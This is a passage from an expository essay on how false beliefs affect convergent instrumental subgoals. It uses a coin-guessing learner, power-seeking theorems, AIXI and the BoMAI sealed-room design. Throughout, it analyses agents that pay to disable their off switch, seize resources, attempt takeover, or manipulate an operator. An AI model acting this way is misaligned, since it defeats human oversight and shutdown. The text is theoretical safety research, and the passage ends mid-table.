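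The learner always backs a side that it thinks has at least an even chance, so it expects at least half a point in every future round. The most it will give up for the switch is therefore at least 0.5 × (10 − 5.26), or 2.37 points. But it never guesses correctly, so it will earn nothing in future rounds with or without the switch, and any points it gives up are a pure loss.

Experience reduces the number of points the learner would give up, but not to zero. Before the first flip, it would give up as many as 3.44 points, because it thinks the coin is probably biased and expects to learn which way. Heads and tails then come up about equally often, so it stops expecting to find a bias, and the most it would give up falls towards 2.37 points.

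The same reasoning leads the agent to seek resources. A second machine that gives another point for each correct guess is worth at least 2.63 points to the agent while the switch works, and at least 5 once the switch is disabled. Owning the second machine would also double the number of points the agent would give up to disable a switch that controlled both. In each case the agent compares sums calculated from the same utility function and probabilities, so its choices are coherent.

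### Goals that reverse the result

The learner prefers to stay on because it expects to do better if it is on than if it is off. A different goal can change this preference even if the learner's beliefs about the coin stay the same. The table shows five goals after many flips, when the learner thinks heads and tails are about equally likely. The last column leaves out whatever the learner pays.

| Payoffs | Expected advantage of being on, per round | What it does about the switch | True effect of disabling the switch |
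|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct guess | 0.5 | Pays up to 2.37 to disable it | 0 |
| 1 for a wrong guess | 0.5 | Pays up to 2.37 to disable it | +2.4 |
| 1 for a correct guess, −1 for a wrong one | 0 | Pays almost nothing | −4.74 |
| −1 for a wrong guess | −0.5 | Pays up to 2.37 to keep it working | −4.74 |
| 1 for a correct guess, and 0.8 a round once it is off | −0.3 | Pays up to 1.42 to keep it working | −3.79 |

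The second row's learner has the goal of guessing wrong, so it guesses whichever side it thinks less likely, or tails if it thinks both equally likely. In practice it guesses tails every time and is wrong on half the flips. It has the same false model as the first row's learner, but staying on actually serves its goal.

In the fourth row, the learner prefers to be shut down because it has to guess and can only lose points. If it could sit out a round without losing points, being on would never be worse than being off, and it wouldn't give up any points to keep the switch working.

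### Errors about the switch

So far the learner has been wrong about the coin and right about the switch. Suppose instead that it believes the chance of shutdown is 0.01 a round. The amount it is guaranteed to be willing to give up to disable the switch then falls to 0.41 points, so it might turn down an offer to disable it for 1 point that it would otherwise have accepted. If it is certain that nobody will ever switch it off, it gives up nothing. If it believes the chance is 0.5, the amount rises to 4.09 points.

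The learner could also be wrong about how to disable the switch. Suppose a lever in the room isn't connected to anything, but the learner is certain that pulling it disables the switch. The learner will give up at least 2.37 points to pull the lever, and the chance of shutdown will still be 0.1.

We therefore need to ask separately whether an agent seeks a subgoal, whether its actions achieve that subgoal, and whether success would serve its final goal. All three learners seek to stay on. The one that pulls the useless lever fails. The one that disables the real switch succeeds but gains nothing, because it never earns a point. The one that wants to be wrong succeeds and benefits.

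The learner is just as hard to turn off whether or not it ever earns a point. It is easier to turn off if it has a false belief about the lever or believes there is no switch, but a false belief about the coin makes no difference.

### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

Several authors have proved general results about such subgoals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent acts in every region, its actions may use up or produce resources, and fixed laws determine what happens next. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows the best plan its resources allow.

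Their theorems concern a region that the agent doesn't care about. Suppose the agent can get resources there by actions that return at least as much as they use, as solar panels eventually produce the energy used to make them, and can do so without disturbing an optimal plan for the other regions. Then at least one optimal plan includes taking resources from the region. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan includes taking resources from the region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as its gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

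In the Bit Universe example, each region is a string of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many ones as possible in every region except one, whose contents it is indifferent to. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region, or all but one, and uses the energy to flip zeros to ones in the other regions.

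The proofs compare the value of plans under a given set of laws. If we replace the real laws with the ones the agent believes in, the same proofs show which plans it will choose. For example, suppose bits in the neglected region yield no energy when burned. An agent that believes they do will burn them and gain nothing. If they do yield energy but the agent is certain they don't, it will leave the region alone.

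Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that assuming a system can maximize expected utility means assuming it is "more or less omniscient". A plan needs a roughly true model to succeed, but to choose a plan, the agent only has to find the best one according to the model it has. Real systems often can't find that plan either, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their own model isn't suited to predicting when a system with limited computing power would start taking resources.

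### Counting goals

Many different goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on, but a few examples don't show how many. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) counts them in Markov decision processes. In these, an agent moves among a finite set of states, each action gives fixed probabilities for the next state, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward.

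They measure how much a state lets an agent achieve by averaging over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave, such as being off, has POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay in the better one has POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

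To define what most goals favour, they take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as the second. For agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, they prove that, given any permanent state, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else, as long as there are at least two alternatives. Shutdown is a permanent state, so most of these agents avoid it.

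POWER averages how well an agent can do over all goals, so large benefits to a minority of goals can outweigh small benefits to the majority. The action that leads to the most POWER therefore isn't always the one most goals favour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment in which one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

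These theorems apply only to optimal policies, and the policy of an agent with a false model usually isn't optimal for the real environment. But if the agent plans perfectly within its model, its policy is optimal for the environment the model describes, so we can apply the theorems to that environment to predict what the agent will try to do. Its plans depend on how many states it could reach by staying on in the model, even if the real environment has thousands of such states and the model only one, or the reverse.

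Turner and colleagues' results are also harder to apply to a learner, because they cover only planning problems with finitely many states. A learner's state includes its beliefs, and the coin learner's count of heads and tails can grow without limit, so its full planning problem has infinitely many states. The results fit better once its beliefs have nearly settled and we can treat it as simply being on or off.

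### Agents that don't choose optimally

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They treat a decision procedure as a function *f*, where *f*(*B* | θ) is the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set *B* when its parameters are θ. The parameters might be a utility function or the reward signal used in training.

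The procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if rearranging the parameters can turn a preference for *A* into a preference for *B*. More precisely, suppose each setting that favours *A* has *n* different rearrangements that favour *B*, and no two of these settings share any of them. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour *B* as favour *A*.

They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Two make death the best outcome, and four make a fruit the best. A utility maximizer therefore goes right in four of the six cases. A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, because changing its parameters doesn't change its choice.

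The theorem doesn't require the agent's model to be true, but if the model is false, we have to distinguish the outcomes the agent aims at from the outcomes it gets. Suppose the ghost is on the right and the fruit is on the left, but the player believes the reverse. In the four cases where he wants fruit, he goes right and dies. In the two where he wants to die, he goes left and survives. His choices are retargetable from death to fruit if we count the outcomes he aims at, and from fruit to death if we count the outcomes he gets. The theorem therefore implies that he will usually try to survive, but also that he will usually die.

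Some errors also prevent retargeting. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm published in 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no reward placed outside that room can change what it learns to do. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can be retargeted. If a key in the first room is worth more than a sword in a later one, the algorithm may stay there, but if we swap the two rewards, it goes to get the sword.

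In the same way, a planner whose hypotheses give it no way to affect its switch won't try to disable it, whatever its goal. The coin learner's model includes the option, but the learner overestimates what it would gain. So the errors most likely to remove the subgoal are those that leave out the danger or the means of avoiding it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because they find more of the available options. If so, these errors should become rarer, though other false beliefs could remain.

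### Choices among sets of lotteries

Rewards that accumulate step by step are a special kind of goal. Tarsney (2025) instead allows any utility function over final outcomes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which partly replies to Gallow, Thorstad and Sharadin's criticism of power-seeking arguments. He uses decision trees that branch at the agent's choices and at chance events, with a fixed probability for each chance branch. At each position in a tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it could obtain by choosing a strategy from there on.

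Tarsney's "random agent" maximizes expected utility, but we know almost nothing about its goals. Its utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. He considers four ways one position might give an agent more power than another.

| The more powerful position | How a random agent chooses between the two |
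|---|---|
| Its lotteries include all of the other's and some more | It is more likely than not to take the more powerful position |
| The other's lotteries lie strictly inside its own, with room on every side | It takes the more powerful position with probability one |
| Its lotteries include all of the other's and some more, after a relabelling of the outcomes | It is at least as likely to take the more powerful position as the other |
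| The other's lotteries lie strictly inside its own, after a relabelling of the outcomes | It is more likely than not to take the more powerful position |

He applies the first two rows to survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so death leaves it with only one lottery. If the agent could get that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then surviving gives it every option that death would, and usually more. This explains the case of the learner that can only lose points. It has to guess every round, so it can't stay on and get the same result as shutting down. It could if it were able to sit out every round without losing points.

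To predict an agent's choices, we must use the agent's own probabilities in the tree. An agent that falsely believes it would do harm just by being on may prefer to shut down, even if it could in fact stay on and do nothing. An agent that falsely believes survival offers many options may give up something to survive and then find that it has none of them.

Tarsney points out that free information never reduces the agent's set of lotteries, since the agent can always ignore it, so seeking information is a convergent instrumental subgoal too. But a false model can make information harmful. The woman described earlier, who wrongly thinks her coin is either fair or two-headed, would give up as much as 1/8 of a point to see the first flip before deciding whether to play on the second, but seeing it lowers her average winnings from 0.7 to 0.63.

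Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of all random agents. Suppose there are three outcomes, and in one position the agent can rule out any one of them and face even odds on the other two. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to get a good result, because the second gives it only a 4/5 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. So even if a random agent's model is perfect, we can't tell which position it is more likely to choose without knowing more about its goals.

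He thinks these results are more predictive for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. The choice of an agent with a wrong model depends on whether it thinks it has such a chance. A weak agent that greatly overestimates its chances might attempt a takeover that is bound to fail, while a strong one that underestimates them might never try.

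### How much error it takes to change a ranking

These examples show that some errors change how an agent should rank its options and others don't. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, has a general test called the simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states it for a learned model whose predictions may be wrong about both rewards and what happens next.

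Let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the true probability of moving to state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let $\hat P$ be the model's probability. The lemma measures the difference between them in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. The model's transition error is the largest such sum for any state and action:

$$\epsilon_m = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \left|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right|.$$

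Let $\epsilon_r$ be the largest error in the predicted reward for any state and action, and suppose that all rewards, real or predicted, lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. In one version of the lemma, the model's estimate of the value of any fixed policy is wrong by at most

$$\Delta = \frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_m R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof bounds three sources of error in a state's value. The error in its immediate reward contributes at most $\epsilon_r$. The error in the probabilities of the next states contributes at most $\gamma\epsilon_m/2$ times the largest possible difference between two values, which is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The error in the values of those next states contributes at most γ*D*, where *D* is the largest error in any state's value. *D* is therefore at most the sum of these three bounds, and solving for *D* gives the formula.

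With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, a reward error of 0.1 can shift a value by up to 1, and a transition error of 0.1 can shift it by up to 4.5. Transition errors can have a larger effect because they can put the agent in the wrong state for many rounds.

Each value is off by at most Δ, so if a model ranks one policy above another by more than 2Δ, the true ranking must be the same. Likewise, if a well-informed agent would prefer disabling its switch by more than 2Δ, so would an agent with the flawed model. The lemma therefore guarantees that the subgoal survives any error Δ smaller than half the well-informed agent's margin of preference.

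Once the coin learner's beliefs have nearly settled, it is right about the switch, so $\epsilon_m$ is zero. But it expects half a point a round and gets nothing, so $\epsilon_r$ is 1/2 and Δ is 5. If disabling the switch loses no points, the learner ranks it 2.37 points above leaving the switch alone. This gap is much less than 2Δ = 10, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that the true ranking is the same, and the two options are actually equally good. If disabling the switch loses one point, the learner still expects to be 1.37 points better off, but it is actually one point worse off.

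Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for an agent to want to disable the switch. Suppose a guesser actually earns half a point a round and faces a 0.1 chance of shutdown. Its rewards never exceed half a point, so $R_{\max}$ is 1/2, and the lemma guarantees that it wants to disable the switch only if its transition error is below about 0.053. A guesser that believes the chance of shutdown is 0.01 has a transition error of 0.18, because it is off by 0.09 on the probability of staying on and by 0.09 on the probability of going off. It fails the test by a wide margin but would still give up 0.41 points to disable the switch.

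*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves on the standard bound with one that grows less than proportionally with the transition error. One can get a bound of this sort by imagining the real process and the modelled one running side by side. Let δ be half the L1 error. We can arrange for the two processes to part ways with probability at most δ in each round, and after that they can differ by at most $R_{\max}$ a round. The total error is then at most

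$$R_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}\right].$$

This is the formula for the value of disabling the switch, with δ in place of the chance of shutdown. If a guesser that earns half a point a round wrongly believes nobody can switch it off, it overvalues its future by 2.37, the maximum this bound allows. The older version allows 4.5. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a bound in terms of δ, the total variation distance, and suggests seeking further improvement in how people train models.

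The lemma uses the model's largest error anywhere, which can be hard to estimate for an agent that has tried only a few things. The survey gives a second version that measures the model's error under the policy that collected the data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from that one. An agent that has never touched its switch may have predicted very well so far and still be badly wrong about what touching it would do.

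### AIXI and its own death

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, has a hypothesis class that weakens the subgoal of self-preservation. Its hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and send back observations and rewards. AIXI's own computation isn't part of any of these programs, so it can't represent its destruction as damage to the machine it runs on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has a similar problem because it also separates the agent from the world. They can represent death only by adding a rule that the agent loses every action that has any effect. They suggest that a framework by Orseau and Ring, which treats the agent as part of its environment, could be a starting point for a better model.

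But AIXI can represent the end of its observations. Some programs never produce another output, so the probabilities AIXI gives to possible next observations can add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, and proves that for an agent that maximizes value, dying in this sense is equivalent to moving to a death state where the reward is always zero. So an AIXI whose rewards were all negative would prefer death, like the coin learner that can only lose points.

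AIXI never observes its own death, so every observation it makes is evidence that it is safe. Its estimate of the risk of dying therefore tends to zero for the course of events it actually experiences, whatever the true risk is.

Suppose the coin learner starts out thinking that the chance of shutdown each round is equally likely to be 0.1 or zero. Its guaranteed price for disabling the switch is then 1.18, half of 2.37. After surviving twenty rounds, it gives a probability of 11% to the chance being 0.1, and the price falls to 0.26. After fifty rounds, the price is about 0.01. If the true chance is 0.1, the learner has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty rounds, but if it does, it will be nearly certain that it was never in danger.

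This doesn't make AIXI indifferent to death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which AIXI still assigns a high probability of death to actions it hasn't tried. Such an agent might never pull an unfamiliar lever because it expects the lever to kill it, but might take no precautions against a danger it has survived every day.

The same hypothesis class could leave other subgoals intact. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that AIXI would probably come to believe that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If it then found a way to take over the world and control that key, it would do so. They assume that a program with access to random numbers can simulate the world, which puts the truth in AIXI's hypothesis class. But AIXI's choice depends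 only on its belief that controlling the key leads to high reward, so a false hypothesis that predicted this could have the same effect.

### BoMAI and the sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also designed an agent to have no such ambitions, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who exchanges text with it and gives it rewards. It works in episodes and tries to maximize only the reward in the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero. BoMAI's reward for the episode is therefore fixed before it could affect the outside world, so gaining power there would not increase that reward.

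Cohen and colleagues recognize that this isn't enough, because BoMAI also has to believe it. Suppose one hypothesis is that its reward is whatever the operator enters, and another is that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell ends up holding. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both fit all the evidence. But under the second hypothesis, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell.

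The prior is meant to favor hypotheses in which the outside world doesn't affect reward during an episode. Each hypothesis can use only a limited amount of working memory during the episode, and the prior multiplies its weight by a factor β, less than one, for each unit in that limit. A hypothesis in which the outside world does affect reward during the episode has to keep track of that world, which should take more memory than treating it as frozen and updating it after the episode, when the same limit doesn't apply. If β is 1/2 and keeping track of the world takes twenty extra units, that hypothesis's prior weight is about a million times smaller, other things being equal. Evidence doesn't change these odds as long as both hypotheses make the same predictions.

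Treating the outside world as frozen is inaccurate, but it causes no errors about anything in the sealed room. BoMAI plans using its most probable hypothesis, so it won't try to influence the outside world if that hypothesis gives it no reason to. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only hypotheses that give it no such reason approaches one.

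The proof assumes that, among sufficiently accurate hypotheses, the harmful ones use more memory than the true one. The evidence offered for this, only as a proof of concept, is that more successful game-playing agents used more memory in larger environments. The proof also assumes that BoMAI's hypothesis class contains the truth, which is needed to show that BoMAI's predictions become accurate.

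A misspecified learner in the same room would therefore have no such guarantee. If the truth isn't in its hypothesis class, its most probable hypothesis could be that its reward depends on tampering outside the room, and it would then try to manipulate the operator. The attempt might do harm there even though it couldn't raise the agent's reward for the episode.

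## What happens when an agent doubts its own model

A strict Bayesian such as BoMAI cannot suspect that all its hypotheses are false, because their probabilities add up to one, which leaves no probability for that possibility. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, compare a scientist using Bayesian methods to an employer who can't fully trust an employee. The employee is the imaginary Bayesian agent doing the calculations, which is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly right, while the scientist knows that every model is an approximation.

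Guarding against a wrong model can make an agent incoherent, even though the wrong model itself does not. Most ways of letting an agent doubt its model require it to depart from Bayes' rule or from expected utility.

### Adding "none of the above"

An agent that doubts its model can't fix it just by adding a catch-all hypothesis that something else is going on. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't specify one. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if someone could calculate this probability, including the catch-all would generally change the other hypotheses' probabilities substantially.

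Suppose the coin learner assigns 1% probability to a catch-all hypothesis under which all sequences of flips are equally likely. After 1,000 alternating flips, the catch-all's probability has risen to about 20%. But the catch-all gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every flip, so the learner predicts no better than before. The rise also doesn't show that the learner has detected the alternation, because any other sequence of 1,000 flips with 500 heads, including one from a fair coin, would have raised the catch-all's probability by the same amount.

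A catch-all can still affect choices if the agent has an attitude to the unknown. Karni and Vierø (2014) model agents that expect to discover things they can't now imagine. Such an agent assigns a probability to making such a discovery and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. An explorer who dreads the unknown might stay at home, and his preferences would still fit expected utility. But this probability and utility don't help him predict what he would find.

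### Testing a model and replacing it

The statistician George Box thought that science needs both estimation, which works within a model, and criticism, which tests the model itself. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, splits the joint probability of the data *y* and an unknown quantity θ into two factors:

$$p(y,\theta \mid A) = p(\theta \mid y, A)\;p(y \mid A),$$

where *A* stands for the model's assumptions, including the prior. The first factor is what a Bayesian believes about θ after seeing the data. Box argues that it "can supply no information about the adequacy of the model". The second is the probability the model gave the data beforehand. To check the model, Box adds up the probabilities of all the results that were no more probable than the one observed. A very small total counts against the model.

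In Box's example, the prior has a mean success rate of 0.2 and carries as much weight as twenty earlier trials. Three of ten new trials succeed, and the total is 0.49, so nothing looks wrong. If eight had succeeded, the estimated success rate would have risen to 0.4 with no sign of trouble, but the total would have been about 0.001. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, therefore recommend drawing Bayesian conclusions only after such checks have failed to discredit the model.

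Gelman and Shalizi check a fitted model by simulating data from it and comparing them with the real data. In a study of American voters, they began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that it fitted badly, so they let the effect vary. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true, and they didn't need a rival model to reject the first one. Physicists likewise knew that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

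The result of a check depends on which feature of the data the learner examines. If the coin learner checked only the number of heads in twenty alternating flips, it would find nothing wrong. If it also counted how often the coin switched sides, it would find perfect alternation, which has a 1 in 92,378 chance under its own model, given ten heads. But nothing in the model specifies that it should count switches.

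An agent that replaces its model after a failed test is not following Bayes' rule, so a bookmaker who knows its plans can exploit it like the woman with the barometer. Suppose the learner will raise its probability of heads on flip 21 from 1/2 to 0.9 if the first twenty flips alternate, starting with heads. Before the first flip, it sells the bookmaker a ticket for 55 cents that pays a dollar if flip 21 is heads, with the sale void unless those twenty flips alternate. If they do, it buys the ticket back for 85 cents and loses 30 cents whatever flip 21 shows. But if the coin always alternates, a learner that kept to Bayes' rule would lose 45 cents, because it would not buy the ticket back and flip 21 would be heads.

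### Enlarging the hypothesis class after a surprise

Binmore proposed handling surprises by giving new events only upper and lower bounds on their probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, keep precise probabilities instead. They construct states from the actions an agent thinks it can take and the consequences it can conceive of. Each state assigns one consequence to each action, so two actions and two consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine.

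They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery, and they link the two sets of preferences by an axiom that its ranking of lotteries with known odds doesn't change. Together with their other axioms, this implies that the new states take probability from the old ones in proportion. For any two old states *s* and *t* that had positive probability,

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(t)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(t)}.$$

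One example from the literature is Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but not finding a new continent. Suppose another explorer gives the first three outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If he then learns that unknown continents are possible and gives finding one a probability of 0.4, the others fall to 0.12, 0.30 and 0.18, keeping the same ratios to each other. Those ratios don't determine the 0.4, so he has to choose it some other way.

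The same rule covers events the agent could describe but had given probability zero, for which Bayes' rule is undefined. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. When people discovered the connection, they gave positive probability to an outcome they had considered impossible and lowered the probability of the others.

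Proportional shifts are not always reasonable, because a new possibility may affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose the woman who thinks her coin is either fair or two-headed learns that the drawer belonged to a magician who also kept weighted coins. This should make her more confident that the coin is two-headed rather than fair. One could reply that the drawer's ownership is ordinary evidence, and that she can update on it after adding weighted coins to her hypotheses.

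An agent that follows this rule is coherent before and after the surprise, but it doesn't get from its old beliefs to its new ones by Bayes' rule. A bookmaker who knew that the surprise was coming could sell the explorer tickets on all three old outcomes for a total of a dollar and buy them back afterward for 60 cents. The explorer loses because the bookmaker knows more than he does, and he could not have found this loss by checking his plans, since he had none for a possibility he couldn't conceive of.

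### Preparing for the worst

An agent can also keep its model and act cautiously in case it is wrong. In the maxmin rule, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the agent has a set *C* of probability functions and picks the action with the highest value of

$$\min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)].$$

The infra-Bayesian agent Ingrid used a rule of this kind when she refused Omega's bets. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, such an agent can allow for parts of the world too complex for it to compute by using sets as hypotheses.

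Hansen and Sargent's robust control, developed for macroeconomics, starts from a single model *q*. The agent imagines an opponent who can change the probabilities to hurt it but pays a penalty for moving away from *q*:

$$V(a) = \min_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}K(p,q)\right\}.$$

*K*(*p*, *q*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of *q* from *p*, and λ measures how worried the agent is that *q* is wrong. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. As λ grows, *V*(*a*) approaches the utility of the worst outcome that has positive probability under *q*.

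Worst-case choice violates independence and the sure-thing principle. An example is bets that pay a dollar on draws from Binmore's urn, which holds ten red balls and twenty that are black or white in an unknown proportion.

| Bet pays on | Worst-case chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 |
| Red or white | 1/3 |
| Black or white | 2/3 |

The agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefers a bet on "black or white" to a bet on "red or white". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in also paying on white, which should make no difference to the choice. No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse.

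### Concern that grows with unexplained evidence

A fixed level of caution has an obvious drawback, since it stays the same however well the model predicts. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the evidence set λ. The agent updates its hypotheses by Bayes' rule, calculates a robust-control value under each one, and averages these values using its current probabilities. Its concern after *t* observations is

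$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{c\,t}\,\ln\frac{\text{probability of the data under the best alternative}}{\text{probability of the data under the agent's best hypothesis}}.$$

The alternatives are a much broader set of probability functions that the agent uses only for this comparison. A smaller *c* makes the agent react more strongly to a poor fit.

In Lanzani's simplest example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.9 and 0.4. Each round it can bet on either side, winning or losing one point, or stay out. An expected-utility agent settles on 0.4 and bets on tails forever, losing an average of 0.2 points a round, although staying out would guarantee zero. Under Lanzani's rule, the average log-ratio approaches 0.081, the divergence of the 0.4 hypothesis from the truth, so λ approaches 0.081/*c*. A robust-control agent refuses to bet on tails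 once λ exceeds 0.405, so an agent following Lanzani's rule stops betting if *c* is below 0.2. It never discovers that betting on heads would earn an average of 0.2 points a round.

Lanzani proves that if the agent eventually settles on one action, the form its choices must take depends on how strongly it reacts to evidence its model doesn't explain.

| Agent | How it chooses in the long run |
|---|---|
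| Its hypotheses can match the results of the action it settles on, and its concern fades when the average log-ratio does | Expected utility |
| Misspecified and lenient: λ shrinks relative to the average log-ratio | Expected utility under the best-fitting hypotheses, as in a Berk-Nash equilibrium |
| Misspecified, with λ proportional to the average log-ratio | Robust control, with concern set by the remaining misfit |
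| Misspecified and demanding: λ grows without limit relative to the average log-ratio | Maxmin over every process that produces only outcomes its hypotheses allow |

The demanding agent overreacts to small errors in its model. If the coin's true chance of heads were 0.41, the agent would eventually stop betting on tails, giving up 0.18 points a round because its model was off by 0.01.

Lanzani defends the proportional rule using two standards. An agent should do about as well as its safest action guarantees, or better, and if its model is nearly right, it should do about as well as possible. Expected utility fails the first standard in the coin game, and always choosing by the worst case fails the second. The proportional rule meets both with a suitable *c*, provided the same hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does and a mild continuity condition holds. The first condition fails when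 the agent chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. The right *c* also varies by problem.

Under the proportional rule, behaviour may also cycle. Lanzani describes a central bank whose model omits the extra variability in inflation that an aggressive policy causes. When the bank is cautious, its model predicts well, its concern fades, and it becomes aggressive. The model then predicts badly, and the bank returns to caution. The bank switches because its trust in its model changes, whereas Nyarko's seller switched back and forth because her beliefs about her customers changed.

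There is some indirect evidence that people hedge in this way. Lanzani cites a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which about 40% of people treated a complex tax schedule as a single flat rate, but 20% fewer acted on that belief. Lanzani knows of no experiment that directly tests whether misspecification makes people more cautious.

### Whether caution is incoherence

Coherence requires a single probability function, so an agent that chooses by the worst case is incoherent. Unlike Omohundro's traveller, though, it gives every option a number, so its preferences can't be circular at any one time. In a single choice, its preferences are more like those of people who violate independence in Allais's problem.

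An agent that doubts its own model can lose money when it chooses in steps. Suppose it owns a ticket that pays on red or white and pays a small fee to swap it for one that pays on black or white. It then learns whether the ball is white. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least 1/3 but the chance of black could be zero, so the agent pays another fee to swap back. It has paid two fees to end up with the ticket it started with. If the ball is white, both tickets pay and the agent has wasted one fee. The loss comes from the agent's inconsistency rather than its ignorance, because the bookmaker needs no information about the urn to cause it.

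The agent can avoid the loss by choosing a complete plan at the start and keeping to it. Its best plan is to make the first swap and refuse the second, which guarantees at least a 2/3 chance of winning. Lanzani concedes that the most direct extension of his rule to agents that plan ahead makes them dynamically inconsistent in some situations, and suggests that such agents could anticipate their own later choices.

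"Incoherent" is therefore accurate but easy to misread, because it applies both to an agent that can be led to lose money through a sequence of swaps and to one that sticks to a cautious plan and does better than a coherent agent with the same hypotheses. The agent departs from expected utility because it doubts its model, not because its model is wrong. A worst-case chooser whose set contains the truth has the same preferences over the urn bets, whereas the misspecified coin learner, which has no doubts, is coherent.

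### What caution does to the off switch

Such doubt doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to turn off. Suppose the coin guesser is sure of an even chance of success on each guess, which it can guarantee by choosing at random. It has one opportunity to disable its switch, and it thinks the chance of shutdown could be anything from 0 to 0.3 a round. With the switch disabled, its future is worth 5 points under every hypothesis. If the switch works, the worst hypothesis is 0.3, and its future is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or 1.35 points. A worst-case chooser therefore pays up to

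$$0.5 \times \left(10 - \frac{1}{0.37}\right) = 3.65$$

points to disable the switch. An expected-utility agent that considered all the chances from 0 to 0.3 equally likely would pay up to 2.58.

Other sets of hypotheses lead to the opposite result. In the table, the machine has to attempt a task every round, and the expected-utility agent spreads its probability evenly over each range.

| What the agent considers possible | Worst-case chooser | Expected-utility agent |
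|---|---|---|
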